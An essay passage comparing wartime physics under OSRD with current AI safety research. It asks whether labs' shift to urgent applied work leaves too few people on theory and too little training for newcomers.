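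Individuals can return. Christiano went from running a theory group to a government post on AI safety and then back to ARC. He thinks his 2016 account of what advanced AI might look like was still a good description in 2026, which suggests that his earlier thinking had not gone out of date while he was away. But he is a prominent researcher, and the organization he had left was still there.

The theory agendas are fragile because they are small. Arb Research counted three people on the learning-theoretic agenda, which seeks a mathematical theory of agents and of what it means for two of them to be aligned. If two of the three researchers moved to urgent work, the agenda would nearly stop. Physics lost most of its leading people to military projects during the war, yet the papers still being published covered a wide range of topics. If AI theory lost its leaders, the harm could last, as it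 did in the German departments that Waldinger studied. The harm would be smaller if those leaders kept up with the subject and could come back, as the American physicists did.

### Who trains newcomers

The war kept young people out of science altogether. AI safety has no draft, and the response to AISI's first call suggests that plenty of people want to enter or stay in the field. The risk is that nearly all newcomers will learn to do the same kind of research.

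Large companies can offer newcomers models to work on and experienced supervisors. The study by Chen and colleagues, for example, was near-term empirical work from Anthropic's fellowship program. Nanda and colleagues advise researchers, especially at an early stage, to set themselves a provisional practical task before following their curiosity. This is sensible for someone who needs quick feedback to learn, but if every newcomer does it, few will get experience with problems that have no obvious test. Ngo fears that the next generation will give up on a fundamental understanding of intelligence "before they even know what they've given up on."

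Some programs also train people in theory. ARC has taken interns, and Arb Research lists a fellowship in agent foundations called Dovetail. Nobody has published a count comparing how many people learn each kind of work, so no one can calculate a training deficit for AI safety as the American Institute of Physics did for wartime science.

Henry Allen Moe's committee thought it took at least six years to turn an 18-year-old into a researcher. If OpenAI's forecast is right, students who start now will finish too late to matter, and the field will depend on people who already have most of the skills. Mathematicians, physicists and economists who change subject could help much sooner, and the Alignment Project recruits such people. If the forecast is a decade too early, failing to train those students in theory would be a serious loss.

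### Specialization by one organization and neglect by the field

OSRD did very little basic research, a reasonable choice for a temporary wartime agency. It could specialize because the universities still existed and its scientists could return to them. The men who warned Congress in 1945 were mostly worried about the country as a whole, where nearly every leading physicist had set aside basic research at the same time.

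The same distinction applies to AI safety. A company team that works only on its own models is not neglecting theory if other people are doing enough of it. Nanda and colleagues were recommending what one more researcher should do, and in 2025 reverse engineering had more people than pragmatic interpretability. But such advice can stop being right once enough people follow it. If ten teams had two theorists each, any one team could reasonably decide that moving its own two would make little difference to a field with twenty, but no theorists would be left if all ten did so. Anthropic changed its priorities a year after DeepMind did, which shows how this could happen without anyone intending it.

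An organization that plans to drop foundational work should therefore find out who else would continue it, and whether they have the people and money to do so. If only two or three people would remain, keeping one researcher on the subject could matter a great deal. An organization that does not want to do the work itself could pay for it elsewhere, as OpenAI does through the Alignment Project. This is close to what Bush wanted, because it keeps the money for basic research away from managers with urgent problems to solve.

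The history also suggests that applied work does not have to displace theory. OSRD's medical contracts opened up subjects that basic researchers went on studying for decades, and an investigation of why a model misbehaved could do the same. This is more likely if companies publish what they find and give staff time to follow up on unexpected results. Secrecy kept OSRD's groups from learning from one another, and AI companies also have commercial and security reasons for secrecy.

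The 1940s do not show how much of the AI safety field's effort should go to theory. Bush could not name the right ratio of basic to applied research even for his own time, and nobody knows how many physicists the country could have spared from radar. The recovery of physics also offers limited reassurance, because it depended on having time to recover. The war delayed some discoveries by perhaps three years, which was bearable. But Christiano and others fear an irreversible loss of control over AI, in which case a theory that came three years late might be useless.

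That possibility does not automatically favor theory. If urgent work would prevent a disaster in the next two years, dropping it to prepare for a later problem would be a mistake, as ignoring radar would have been for physicists in 1940. The better choice depends largely on whether existing methods will keep working as AI becomes more capable, and the history of wartime science provides no evidence on that.
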